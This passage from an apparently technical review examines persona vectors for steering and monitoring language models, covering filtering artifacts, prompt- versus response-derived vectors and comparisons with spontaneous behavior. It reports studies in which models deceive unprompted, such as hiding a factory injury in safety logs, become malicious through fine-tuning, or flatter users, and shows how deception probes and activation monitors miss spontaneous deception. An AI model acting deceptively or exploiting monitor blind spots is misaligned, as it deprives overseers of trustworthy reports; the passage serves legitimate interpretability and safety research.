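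The filter should discard fewer responses for sycophancy. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found that three ordinary chat models scored only 4 to 34 percent for sycophancy and hallucination without steering, so the positive prompts have to change the model's behavior. But flattery is seldom forbidden, so outright refusals should be rare. The typical response that fails the filter would be a polite answer that considers both sides.

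The filter may also remove some responses from the negative arm for sycophancy. One question in the audit by Zeng and colleagues asks whether the model agrees that social media has made society shallower. A model told to be candid might sincerely agree, and the judge could mistake this for sycophancy. Removing such honest agreement from the negative arm would make the vector partly represent agreeing with people.

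Of the three traits, hallucination is the most likely to lose many negative-arm responses. Another question in the audit asks for the main points of Einstein's unpublished paper on telepathy. A model told to invent things can easily do so, but a model told to be accurate may also invent an answer, because the instruction doesn't give it knowledge. If the judge scores that response as hallucinated, the filter discards it. These losses should be concentrated in questions about obscure or nonexistent things.

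Filtering may also strengthen the connection between hallucination and refusal. A good negative-arm answer to the telepathy question says that no such paper is known, which resembles a refusal. Suppose 20 percent of positive-arm responses and 70 percent of negative-arm responses decline to answer like this. The filter removes these responses from the positive arm but keeps them in the negative arm, where their share rises because the filter discards made-up answers. If that share reaches 90 percent, the gap between the arms grows from 50 to 90 percentage points. Some of this difference belongs in the vector, since admitting ignorance is the opposite of making things up. But the vector may then also affect whether the model refuses harmful requests.

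Tang and colleagues found such an effect with vectors from the standard recipe. They fine-tuned three models on data that encourages hallucination, with and without adding the hallucination vector during training. They removed the vector before testing the models on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Adding the vector at full strength during training lowered the success rate of these requests from 61 to 22 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, from 72 to 4 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 91 to 6 percent in Qwen2.5-14B. Hallucination stayed at 70 percent or higher in all three models.

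This fits the idea that the vector points partly from refusing toward answering. If adding the vector during training already pushes the model to answer, the model learns less of that push itself and keeps more of its tendency to refuse. Tang and colleagues conclude more cautiously that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal. Each result comes from a single training run, and they didn't test unfiltered vectors, so the filter may not have caused the entanglement, though it evidently didn't prevent it.

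### Uneven survival across questions

If the model expresses the trait more often on some questions than others, filtering leaves the two arms with different mixes of questions. The vector then also reflects the questions' topics. Suppose researchers ask one question about a lost wallet and one about how to treat animals, and collect 50 responses to each in both arms. All the negative-arm responses pass. In the positive arm, 45 of the wallet responses pass but only 15 of the animal ones, because the model usually refuses to endorse cruelty to animals.

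Let $c_w$ and $c_a$ be the average contributions of the two topics to the activations. Wallet responses now make up 75 percent of the positive arm but 50 percent of the negative arm, so the subtraction leaves

$$(0.75c_w + 0.25c_a) - (0.5c_w + 0.5c_a) = 0.25(c_w - c_a)$$

The "evil" vector now points partly from animals toward wallets. If the trait part has length 4 and $c_w - c_a$ is perpendicular to it with length 8, the leak has length 2. The vector's cosine with the trait part is 0.89, before counting any instruction artifact. A monitor using this vector would give a slightly higher evil reading to kind advice about a wallet than to kind advice about animals.

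The real size of such leaks is unknown, but topics can have large effects on activations. When Lu and colleagues analyzed ordinary chat responses, the main directions of variation among their roles accounted for only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations. They suggest that much of the rest reflects content and syntax. With twenty questions instead of two, individual leaks would often partly cancel, unless the questions that survive have something in common. With $s_q^+$ and $s_q^-$ as the shares of each arm's surviving responses that answer question $q$, the general formula is

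$$\text{leak} = \sum_q (s_q^+ - s_q^-)\,c_q$$

Filtering each arm separately introduces the leak. Before filtering, every question has the same share of the responses in both arms, so the leak is zero.

Researchers can prevent this by matching each positive-arm response with a negative-arm response to the same question and discarding both if either fails. In the example, this removes 40 good negative-arm responses along with the 40 failures.

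| Filter | Positive arm (wallet, animals) | Negative arm (wallet, animals) | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | none, but 40 refusals remain |
| Each arm separately | 45, 15 | 50, 50 | $0.25(c_w - c_a)$ |
| Matched pairs | 45, 15 | 45, 15 | none |

Wallet responses now make up 75 percent of each arm, so the topics cancel. Matching each positive prompt with its own negative prompt also keeps the arms balanced across prompt pairs. Balancing does not remove the instruction artifact, because the two arms still have opposing instructions.

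Published descriptions of the filter usually give a cutoff for each arm without saying whether one failed response removes the whole pair. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report their yields as shares of generated pairs, which suggests that they filtered in pairs. Filtering this way lowers the yield. If 60 percent of the positive arm and 90 percent of the negative arm pass, and failures in the two arms are unrelated, only 54 percent of pairs survive.

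Matching also doesn't give the questions equal weight. Three quarters of the surviving pairs are about the wallet, so if evil answers about the wallet are mostly greedy and those about animals are mostly cruel, the vector will lean toward greed. Computing a separate difference for each question and averaging them gives the questions equal weight and also cancels the topics, without discarding any good negative-arm responses. But half the weight then falls on the animal question, which has only 15 positive-arm responses, and this makes the vector noisier. If no positive-arm responses to a question survive, neither method can include it.

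Keeping only the most extreme responses can make the imbalance worse. In the threshold test by Geng and colleagues, each pole had 15 candidate responses per situation, and the strictest rule kept the ten most extreme at each pole without balancing the situations. The ten responses at one pole could all have come from one situation, and the ten at the other pole from a different one. This may have contributed to the lower agreement under that rule, although having fewer responses could also explain it.

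Matching responses is harder when the behavior depends on the situation. Zhuang and colleagues faced this problem because models tend to check their work at difficult points and do routine calculation elsewhere. Subtracting one from the other can leave traces of the problem's subject and difficulty in the vector. They ran the model on the questions alone, found the four main directions in which its activations differed between questions, and removed those directions from the vector. This raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on its own and by 0.8 points when added to the filter. The method requires no matched responses, but it removes any part of the behavior that lies along those four directions.

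## Comparison with vectors made from prompts or response text alone

Extracting vectors from responses brings problems with refusals, low yields and uneven mixes of questions. A prompt-only vector avoids these problems because researchers extract it before the model writes anything. If it worked as well as a filtered vector, researchers would have little reason to generate and judge thousands of responses just to steer a model.

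### Changing only the source of the activations

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared sources of activations while keeping the rest of the steering procedure the same. The experiments steered chat versions of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B toward 20 behaviors in four families. Eleven behaviors were mentions of ordinary things such as cats or coffee, and seven were personas or styles such as angry, flattering or full of emoji. The other two families had one behavior each, refusing to answer and giving false or nonsensical answers.

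The prompt for the emoji style tells the model to use many emoji and then asks for a calming evening habit. One source contains only this prompt, another adds an emoji-filled answer, and a third contains only the answer. The researchers took either the last token's activation or the average activation over all tokens from each source. They used 16 source texts per behavior and turned the activations into vectors with five standard methods (four on Qwen), including difference in means.

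They then steered the models on unrelated questions such as "What supports creativity?" An answer counted as a success if a judge model, Qwen2.5-14B, rated it as showing the behavior and still readable. The researchers tried several layers and strengths for each vector and kept the best result. The table gives success rates averaged over the vector methods and the four families.

| Source text | Tokens read | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Average |
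|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | last | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Prompt | all | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | last | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Prompt and answer | all | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Answer | last | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
| Answer | all | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

Adding an answer to the prompt raised average success from 0.333 to 0.426 when the researchers averaged activations over all tokens, but lowered it from 0.476 to 0.248 when they used only the last token's activations. Answer text alone did poorly with both methods, even though it shows the behavior openly.

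Keeping the best of many settings inflates all of these numbers. To measure this effect, Ye and colleagues chose the layers and strength on some questions and tested them on others. The last prompt token still beat averaged answer text by 0.20 on Llama, 0.29 on Qwen and 0.28 on Gemma, only slightly less than in the table. They did not report this check for the much smaller gap between the last prompt token and the average over prompt and answer, which is reversed on Qwen.

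### Activations just before the model acts

Ye and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that, at the last token of the prompt, the model has processed the instruction and is about to carry it out. They call this point the execution boundary. An activation at the end of a finished answer may record that the behavior occurred without making the model more likely to repeat it.

One test of the idea used partial answers that stop just before the behavior appears. For example, the vector for making a model mention dogs came from the activation after "Mornings feel easier when I see my". When an instruction and three worked examples came before the partial answer, the resulting vectors succeeded in 39 percent of cases on Llama, 64 percent on Qwen and 63 percent on Gemma. On all three models, they did better than vectors taken from the last token of an ordinary prompt.

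Success fell to 16, 20 and 28 percent with the worked examples but no instruction, and was 34, 56 and 56 percent with the instruction but no examples. It is therefore not enough for the model to be about to show the behavior. Much of the useful signal in these vectors seems to depend on the model having been told what to do.

Another test used 16 simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word. Vectors taken just before the answer made the model perform the task far more often than vectors averaged over a finished pair such as "big" and "small". The researchers scored these tasks by matching text, so a judge's preferences can't explain the result. But only the prompts that stopped before the answer included an instruction or examples, so the test changed both the token position and the information in the prompt.

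In the main comparison, where the instruction was present in both conditions, reading the last token after the answer instead of before it lowered success on all three models. The effect varied by behavior. With difference in means on Gemma, reading after the answer worked better for mentioning things (0.847 against 0.709) and for nonsense (0.971 against 0.886), but almost never produced refusals.

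Ye and colleagues also tried to remove the useful component from answer-based vectors. For each behavior, they took the main direction $u$ in which activations at the execution boundary differed between the behavior and its contrast. They then subtracted the part of the answer-based vector $v$ that lay along it:

$$v_{\text{ablated}} = v - \frac{v \cdot u}{\lVert u \rVert^2}\,u$$

Success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 on Gemma, from 0.527 to 0.334 on Qwen and from 0.231 to 0.149 on Llama for vectors averaged over prompt and answer. It fell by 0.03 to 0.07 for vectors from answers alone, which started lower.

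This is good evidence that the two kinds of vector share a component that matters for steering, but weaker evidence about what that component represents. The direction $u$ comes from prompts that ask for the behavior, so it could contain the trait, the instruction and the preparation to act. Removing $u$ would weaken steering whichever of these produced the effect. Steering also kept more than half of its original success in every case after $u$ was removed.

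### What a visible trait is worth

These results show that a response can display the trait clearly enough to pass the filter and still be a poor source for steering. The clearest case is nonsense on Gemma, where difference-in-means vectors averaged over nonsensical answers succeeded 1.4 percent of the time, while vectors from the last prompt token succeeded 88.6 percent. A model that reads a false statement may represent it as false without becoming more likely to write one.

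However, the usual recipe for persona vectors averages over the response tokens with the system prompt still in the model's input, and none of the six sources does exactly this. The average over prompt and answer also includes the tokens of the instruction and the question, while the answer-only source removes both from the input. The usual recipe therefore lies between these two sources, which scored 0.426 and 0.198.

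Rerunning the model on its responses without the system prompt would reduce the instruction artifact, but the poor results for answer text suggest that it might also remove much of the vector's steering effect.

Traits that run through a whole answer should suffer less from this. Ye and colleagues point out that once a model has begun an answer in a certain style, its activations also help it continue in that style. For example, partway through an angry answer, the model is about to write more angry words. The table shows that on Gemma, with difference in means, answer text worked much better for personas than for nonsense.

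| Source of the Gemma vector | Personas and styles | Nonsense | All four families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, last token | 0.934 | 0.886 | 0.767 |
| Prompt and answer, all tokens | 0.969 | 0.957 | 0.786 |
| Answer, all tokens | 0.670 | 0.014 | 0.324 |

The strongest vectors in the study came from a method that should retain much of any instruction artifact. It takes the activation for a question with an instruction, worked examples and a partial answer, then subtracts the activation for the same question and partial answer alone. Because this contrast is one-sided, everything the instruction and examples add stays in the vector. On Gemma, averaging these differences gave a success rate of 0.863, compared with 0.601 for an ordinary contrast with examples that lacked the behavior. The corresponding rates were 0.725 and 0.584 on Qwen, and 0.546 and 0.348 on Llama.

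Some of this gain probably comes from matching the question and partial answer exactly, which cancels their effects. But a method that keeps the instruction's full effect can still steer very well, so a high steering score is not evidence that a vector is free of instruction artifacts.

### Why earlier work favored responses

Ye and colleagues note that Chen and colleagues, who used a small set of persona traits, reached a different conclusion about source text. That conclusion fits Chen and colleagues' decision to average over response tokens. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the studies differ in several ways that affect the ranking.

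The choice of behaviors is probably the most important difference between the studies. Personas make up only a quarter of the overall score in the newer study, and its main figures also average over vector methods that the persona recipe doesn't use. When difference in means was used for personas on Gemma, averaging over the prompt and answer did slightly better than using the last prompt token. Ye and colleagues give this breakdown only for Gemma, so the ranking could differ on the other models.

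Another likely reason is that the answer-only source leaves out the system prompt. Chen and colleagues also averaged over many more responses. An average over 16 answers is noisier than one over hundreds, which would hurt answer-based vectors more than prompt-based vectors, which use no sampled text.

The success rates also depend on the judge. When Ye and colleagues had Gemma-3-27B rescore the outputs, it was far more lenient. Average success across the three models rose to 0.84 for the last prompt token, 0.80 for prompt and answer, and 0.63 for answers alone. Answers alone were still the weakest source, but their success rate was now three quarters of that for the last prompt token, up from less than half with the original judge. On a sample of 400 outputs, the original judge agreed with independent labels 87 percent of the time overall and 84 percent for personas.

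Choosing the best of many settings could also change a close ranking, since a source whose results vary a lot is more likely to produce one unusually good score. It can't explain why answer text did so much worse, a gap that remained in the test on separate questions.

Results from another personality study don't support a general preference for the last prompt token. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits as each of 406 fictional characters. The answers gave each character a score on every trait, and the model's explanations of its answers became the character's description. They then prompted the model with a description and a question, but not the scores. They recorded the activations at the last prompt token, the average over the prompt, and the average over the response,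 then used regression to find the direction that best predicted each score.

In the steering test, the model had to pick the five statements that suited it best from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. The vector averaged over the prompt shifted the choices most reliably. The response vector worked more gradually and less reliably, and the last-token vector failed to steer reliably. When the prompt also described a character, neither the prompt vector nor the response vector had any visible effect.

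The prompt average may have succeeded partly because of wording. Five of the ten test statements came from the questionnaire that the character descriptions were based on, so the vector could have picked up the questionnaire's vocabulary as well as extraversion. Frising and Balcells averaged responses to ten general questions, including one about the primary colors, so many of the responses had little to do with personality, and a judge might have removed them.

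A fixed vector may also only roughly reproduce the effect of a prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) argues that prompting works like steering with a different strength at each token, whereas most steering methods use the same strength at every token. If so, a vector taken from a single token position or averaged over many will not fully capture what the prompt does.

### Vectors with and without instructions

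Multiple-choice questions make it easier to isolate the effect of an instruction, because the whole response can be a single token. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) used them to build vectors for 36 behaviors on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

The simplest of Braun's seven prompt types has no instruction. It is a question followed by either the answer that shows the behavior or the answer that doesn't, and Braun compares the activations at the answer token. Three other types keep the answers and add an instruction, five worked examples, or both. The remaining three have the same additions but no answer, so Braun reads the activation at the end of the prompt.

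Each vector came from 250 questions, and Braun tested it on 500 others by measuring how far it shifted the model's preference toward the answer showing the behavior. For the same behavior, vectors from different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but their average effects were similar and no prompt type was clearly best.

The averages don't show how often steering failed. It shifted the preference the wrong way on 29 to 43 percent of questions, depending on the prompt type. A behavior that was easy to steer with one type of vector was usually easy to steer with the others, but the individual questions that responded well varied much more. Vectors with similar averages can therefore affect the same question differently.

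Instructions made the vectors more consistent. With an instruction and no answer, about ten pairs of prompts were enough to produce a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the vector from the full data. With answers and no instruction, most behaviors needed about 100 pairs. Braun found that steering worked better for behaviors whose training examples agreed more in direction, but adding an instruction increased this agreement without improving steering.

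The instruction itself could produce this pattern by shifting every pair in much the same way. The pairs would then agree more closely even if the shift had little effect on the behavior. Another possible explanation is that Braun's test favored vectors built without an added instruction, because none of its questions had one. The task, choosing between two answers, is also much simpler than writing a malicious reply, and the study covered only one model.

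### Descriptions, dialogues and stories

Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared ways of eliciting evil in free text from OLMo-3-7B, a base model with no training in following instructions. In the description method, the prompt portrays a character called Alex as malicious, and the model continues a sentence about what Alex would do. In the dialogue method, the model sees example conversations with a malicious Alex and then writes Alex's next turn in a new conversation. In the story method, the model sees example stories and then continues a neutral scenario.

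Only the description states what Alex is like, while the other two methods rely on examples. The researchers then selected responses with the same kind of filter, and also made a vector from all three sets together. They tested each vector on prompts in all three formats. Without steering, average evil scores were between 1.3 and 1.9 out of 100, and the table shows how much each vector raised them.

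| Source of the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogues | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Stories | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |
| All three | +9.0 | +20.1 | +8.3 |

Every gain was statistically significant except the dialogue vector's gain on stories. All four vectors had by far their largest effect on dialogues, so the test format mattered more than the source of the vector. The dialogue vector had the smallest gain of the four on dialogues, so it can't simply have captured the dialogue format. The vectors showed this pattern even though the three separate ones had cosines below 0.5 with one another.

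The result was less reassuring on a second model, Apertus-8B, where each of the three vectors beat the other two in its own format. The dialogue vector scored 18.6 on dialogues and 5.3 on stories, while the story vector scored 11.1 on dialogues and 21.3 on stories. These vectors therefore seem partly specific to how the researchers elicited the trait.

The vectors also differed in ways that an average evil score does not measure. They produced somewhat different kinds of evil. On OLMo, the description vector led to more attacks in response to a challenge, while the dialogue vector led to more harm justified by moral beliefs and very little sadism. Text steered with the description vector was also less coherent, averaging 56 out of 100 compared with about 71 for the other two.

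Some of the disagreement in direction could be random. Braun found that with 5 to 30 training examples, vectors from the same prompt type varied too much to reveal differences between types. If the researchers generated about 100 dialogue pairs, as they did in their main experiments, the 14 percent yield left about 14 pairs for the dialogue vector. Splitting each set of responses in half and comparing the two resulting vectors would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

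### Why equal steering doesn't mean equal vectors

How can vectors that point in such different directions have similar effects? Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behavior doesn't determine a unique steering vector. When steering is weak, the change it makes to the model's outputs is approximately

$$\Delta o \approx \alpha J v$$

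Here $o$ contains the model's score for every possible next token, and the matrix $J$ describes how those scores respond to small changes in the activation. Now suppose there is a direction $n$ with no effect on the outputs, so that $Jn = 0$. Then

$$J(v+n) = Jv + Jn = Jv$$

The vectors $v$ and $v+n$ steer identically, so if $n$ were an instruction artifact, no steering test could detect it.

A direction with zero effect on every output may not exist, since $J$ changes from prompt to prompt and a model has far more possible tokens than activation dimensions. But most steering studies compare only an average trait score, and many different vectors can change that score by the same amount. For weak steering, the change is about $\alpha\, g \cdot v$, where $g$ is the score's sensitivity to each number in the activation. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, vectors that produce the same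 change can still differ in 4,095 dimensions.

Consider the vectors $g + n_1$ and $g + n_2$, where $g$, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are mutually perpendicular. Both change the score by the same amount. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are as long as $g$, the cosine between the two vectors is 0.5, and if they are three times as long, it is 0.1. The low cosines in the studies by Braun and by Moskvoretskii and colleagues are therefore compatible with the vectors sharing one effective component and differing in everything else. The shared component could include an artifact, such as a tendency to play whatever character the prompt suggests.

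To test their argument, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B for five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. They added random perpendicular directions to each vector and measured the change in trait scores with Cohen's $d$, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. The change averaged 0.12 on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen. Researchers conventionally treat values below 0.2 as negligible.

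They also compared each difference-in-means vector with the main axis of variation in the same activations. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores differed by less than 0.27 in every case.

These experiments support the weaker claim about trait scores better than the claim about identical outputs. Adding a direction as long as the vector itself changed Llama's next-token scores 54 to 84 percent as much as the original steering did, and Qwen's 85 to 105 percent as much. The trait classifiers did not detect most of this change. In another test, $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness.

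Similar scores can also mean that neither vector had much effect. The two sentiment vectors on Llama with a cosine of −0.54 pointed in largely opposite directions but produced similar sentiment. Comparing text steered by each vector with unsteered text would show whether both changed the sentiment in the same way.

Vectors extracted from different data can point in similar directions and still fail to change a model's behavior. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studied vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect what actually influenced its answer. On Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different sets of examples had cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64 with one another, but steering with them had no effect on behavior.

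For the same reason, the similar averages for prompt-only vectors and vectors that include an answer don't show that the two contain the same thing, or that either is free of instruction artifacts. Such differences matter most for monitoring. Suppose a vector is $g + n$, where $g$ and $n$ are perpendicular and equally long, and adding $n$ to the activations doesn't change the trait score. A monitor that projects activations onto the vector still responds as strongly to movement along $n$ as to movement along $g$.

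## Comparison with behavior nobody asked for

A persona vector can steer a model well and still contain an artifact of the instruction. Comparing vectors from instructed responses with vectors from spontaneous behavior is a better test than steering. This requires a model that shows the trait without being instructed to. Chatbots sometimes deceive or flatter people unprompted, and researchers can fine-tune a model to be malicious.

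### Deception with and without an instruction

Luikham made the most direct comparison, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every system prompt describes a scenario and states a fact, and the user then asks about that fact. In one instructed scenario, the model runs a fleet of delivery vehicles, one of which needed remote help to finish a delivery. The system prompt tells the model either to answer honestly, to fabricate, or to omit the truth. In one spontaneous scenario, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a failed guard injured a worker. Reporting the failure would bring heavy fines, but nothing in the prompt tells the model to lie.

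Luikham computed difference-in-means directions for instructed and spontaneous fabrication, and did the same for omission. Over the response tokens at layer 35, the cosine similarity between the instructed and spontaneous directions was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 for random directions. At the last prompt token, it was 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission.

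In the two-factor model, the instructed vector is the instruction artifact $2a$ plus the trait part $b$, and the spontaneous vector is $b$ alone. A cosine of 0.519 would then mean the artifact is about 1.6 times as long as the trait part, and a cosine of 0.435 would mean it is 2.1 times as long. These figures probably overstate the artifact, because noise and differences between the two sets of scenarios also lower the cosine. Luikham found that the cosine rose after removing the direction that distinguishes the two settings, so the setting accounts for at least some of the disagreement.

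This comparison doesn't test filtered vectors directly, because a judge sorted only the spontaneous responses. But filtering the instructed responses would probably have changed the fabrication direction very little. In the steering experiments, unsteered responses averaged 92.8 out of 100 for fabrication when the prompt asked for it and 0.0 when it asked for honesty. The omission scores were 80.2 and 1.1, so a filter might have removed more of those responses. Deception is also a behavior rather than a character trait, so the cosines for evil could be quite different.

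### Steering and detecting deception

Luikham then added each direction to the activations at layers 19 to 32 while the model answered both kinds of prompt. The table shows average deception scores for directions taken from the last prompt token, which steered best overall.

| Prompts and goal of steering | No steering | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous, less fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
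| Spontaneous, more fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Spontaneous, less omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
| Spontaneous, more omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Told to fabricate, less fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Told to be honest, more fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| Told to omit, less omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |
| Told to be honest, more omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

The instructed direction did better in six of the eight comparisons, including both tests of spontaneous fabrication. The model rarely fabricated spontaneously, so Luikham also analyzed the scenarios where it had separately. Steering against the instructed direction made 97 percent of those answers honest, compared with 86 percent for the spontaneous direction and 35 percent for random ones. The sample was small, so the gap between 97 and 86 percent may be due to chance.

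Persona vectors come from response tokens, and among directions taken from those tokens, the instructed ones had an even clearer advantage at reducing spontaneous deception. At the same strength, the instructed fabrication direction lowered the score from 6.2 to 2.0, while the spontaneous one raised it to 20.4. Both also damaged the model badly. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 4.81 to 48 with the instructed direction and 44 with the spontaneous one. Directions from the last prompt token raised it only to about 7 or 8.

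These results support using instructed vectors for steering, even to change spontaneous behavior. Luikham suggests that instructed deception is more explicit in the activations, so its directions have stronger effects. The instruction artifact could also explain part of the effect, since a direction toward "answer honestly" should reduce deception even if it doesn't match how the model deceives on its own.

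Luikham trained probes to distinguish deceptive from honest responses and tested them in both settings. The probes detected deception better in the spontaneous data. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on deceptive responses and the accuracy on honest ones, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Training data | Test data | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed, response | Instructed, response | 1.000 |
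| Spontaneous, response | Instructed, response | 0.980 |
| Spontaneous, response | Spontaneous, response | 0.934 |
| Instructed, last prompt token | Spontaneous, response | 0.893 |
| Spontaneous, last prompt token | Spontaneous, last prompt token | 0.530 |

A probe trained on spontaneous deception worked almost perfectly on instructed deception. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, and much weaker when the probes had to distinguish between fabrication, omission and honesty. A probe trained on instructed responses to make this distinction correctly classified 99.5 percent of honest answers but only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 percent of omissions, so a monitor like this would miss most of the deception that matters in practice.

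Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, which would force a probe to learn something more general, and that its noisier labels may keep a probe from relying on quirks of the setting. Probes trained on the instructed data may also learn to detect the instruction, since it always matches the label, and this would also explain the result.

The last row of the table matters for monitoring before a response begins. Chen and colleagues found that projections at that token predicted trait expression, but their system prompts ranged from discouraging the trait to encouraging it. Suppose half the responses come from an evil prompt and have an average evil score of 80, while the other half come from a helpful prompt and average 10, with a standard deviation of 15 in each group. A projection that only identified the prompt would correlate with the scores at 0.92, but it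 would not predict differences in score between responses to the same prompt.

Luikham's spontaneous prompts contain no instruction that reveals whether the behavior will occur, and on them the probe at the last prompt token did little better than chance. Good predictions across contrasting prompts are therefore weak evidence that a persona vector can predict spontaneous changes. The test used different scenarios and a different behavior, so it doesn't show that a persona vector would also fail under a fixed system prompt. The spontaneous direction from that same token still steered the model, so a token position can be useful for controlling a behavior even when probes there detect it poorly.

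### Sycophancy without sycophancy prompts

In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested whether vectors for general roles can reduce sycophancy. They used vectors for a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate from the collection that Lu and colleagues had built from filtered role-play responses. Each vector points from the model's default character to the role, and none of the prompts used to build it targeted sycophancy.

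For comparison, a direction was extracted with contrastive activation addition from about 2,000 survey questions, each with one sycophantic and one honest answer. The extraction doesn't depend on instructing the model to flatter anyone, but the behavior isn't fully spontaneous either, because the researchers supplied the answers.

Each of the test's 300 philosophical questions included the user's opinion and two possible answers, one of which agreed with it. Without steering, Gemma 2 27B chose the agreeing answer 59.7 percent of the time and Qwen 3 32B 84 percent. The table shows the change in the model's preference for that answer, measured as a difference in log-probabilities, and in how often the model chose it.

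| Vector | Gemma: preference | Gemma: choices (points) | Qwen: preference | Qwen: choices (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled sycophancy direction | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random, same strength as roles | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

On average, the role vectors reduced the preference for agreeing 68 percent as much as the labeled direction did on Gemma and 98 percent as much on Qwen. When measured by the answers the models chose, the role vectors had about the same effect as the labeled direction on Gemma but only 62 percent of its effect on Qwen.

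The Qwen result is also less specific to these vectors than it looks. Random vectors had varied and sometimes large effects on Qwen, and the effects for the three roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 on Gemma.

A model that disagreed with everything would also score well on this test, so Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. It answered all 16 correctly when steered with the skeptic vector, the judge vector or the labeled direction, and also without steering. With the devil's advocate vector, 13 answers were correct and three were unclear. An earlier abstract of *Playing Devil's Advocate* stated that role vectors, unlike the labeled direction, preserved accuracy when the user was right. That advantage disappeared in the revised results because the original keyword scorer had missed correct answers.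 The new grader, an AI model, was not blinded to which vector had produced each response, and 16 claims are too few to rule out a small loss of accuracy.

Every role vector had a cosine similarity below 0.17 in absolute value with the labeled direction. This mainly confirms that very different vectors can have similar effects on one score. It isn't evidence of an instruction artifact, because being skeptical is different from being unsycophantic. The role names weren't a reliable guide to the vectors' effects either. Steering toward agreeable roles such as peacekeeper did not reliably increase sycophancy. Steering toward the scientist role reduced it on Gemma, but on Qwen the reduction came from steering away from that role.

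Kelkar and colleagues didn't test the sycophancy persona vector itself. Even if someone did, a low cosine with the labeled direction would be hard to interpret, because sycophancy covers several behaviors. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) computed difference-in-means directions for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user. The cosine between the two agreement directions was about 0.99 in the early layers but fell below 0.2 in the middle layers. The praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both throughout. A vector extracted from responses filtered for insincere flattery could therefore differ from one based on agreement simply because they represent different behaviors.

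### Models that became malicious through training

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. This effect, called emergent misalignment, lets researchers collect evil responses without prompting for them.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) extracts a direction from emergently misaligned models using 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so averaging the differences within pairs is very close to the comparison that would remove the instruction artifact from an evil vector. The study cautions that the direction may also capture differences in content or style, and uses it to trace how misalignment arises, not to measure misalignment.

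The next step is to calculate this direction's cosine with a prompted evil vector. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. A crosscoder learns a set of directions that describe the activations of two models, which can be used to find what fine-tuning changed. The direction most responsible for the misalignment had a cosine of 0.171 with a toxic persona vector made by the method of Chen and colleagues. This is about ten times the value expected for random directions, but still low. Earlier work had found cosines approaching 0.4.

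Even this overlap may not be specific to malice, because the same direction had a cosine of 0.175 with a vector for a refusal persona. Both values could come from something that many persona vectors share, such as a departure from the default character. But the low cosines don't prove that prompted vectors are mostly artifact. A crosscoder finds directions very differently from a difference in means, and *Delta-Crosscoder* suggests that its direction combines several misaligned behaviors.

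One possible artifact in an evil vector is the model's description of itself. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of harmful data, then asked each model whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned one. The models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports chose the misaligned description in 96 to 100 percent of trials. The models trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice always chose the aligned one, although they too gave many harmful answers.

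In a preliminary analysis of activations, the directions for harmful behavior and for self-assessment were nearly perpendicular in every model. A system prompt such as "You are an evil AI" is meant to elicit evil behavior, but it also describes the model as evil. An evil vector may therefore include a self-description that some spontaneously harmful models lack, and the filter can't remove it.

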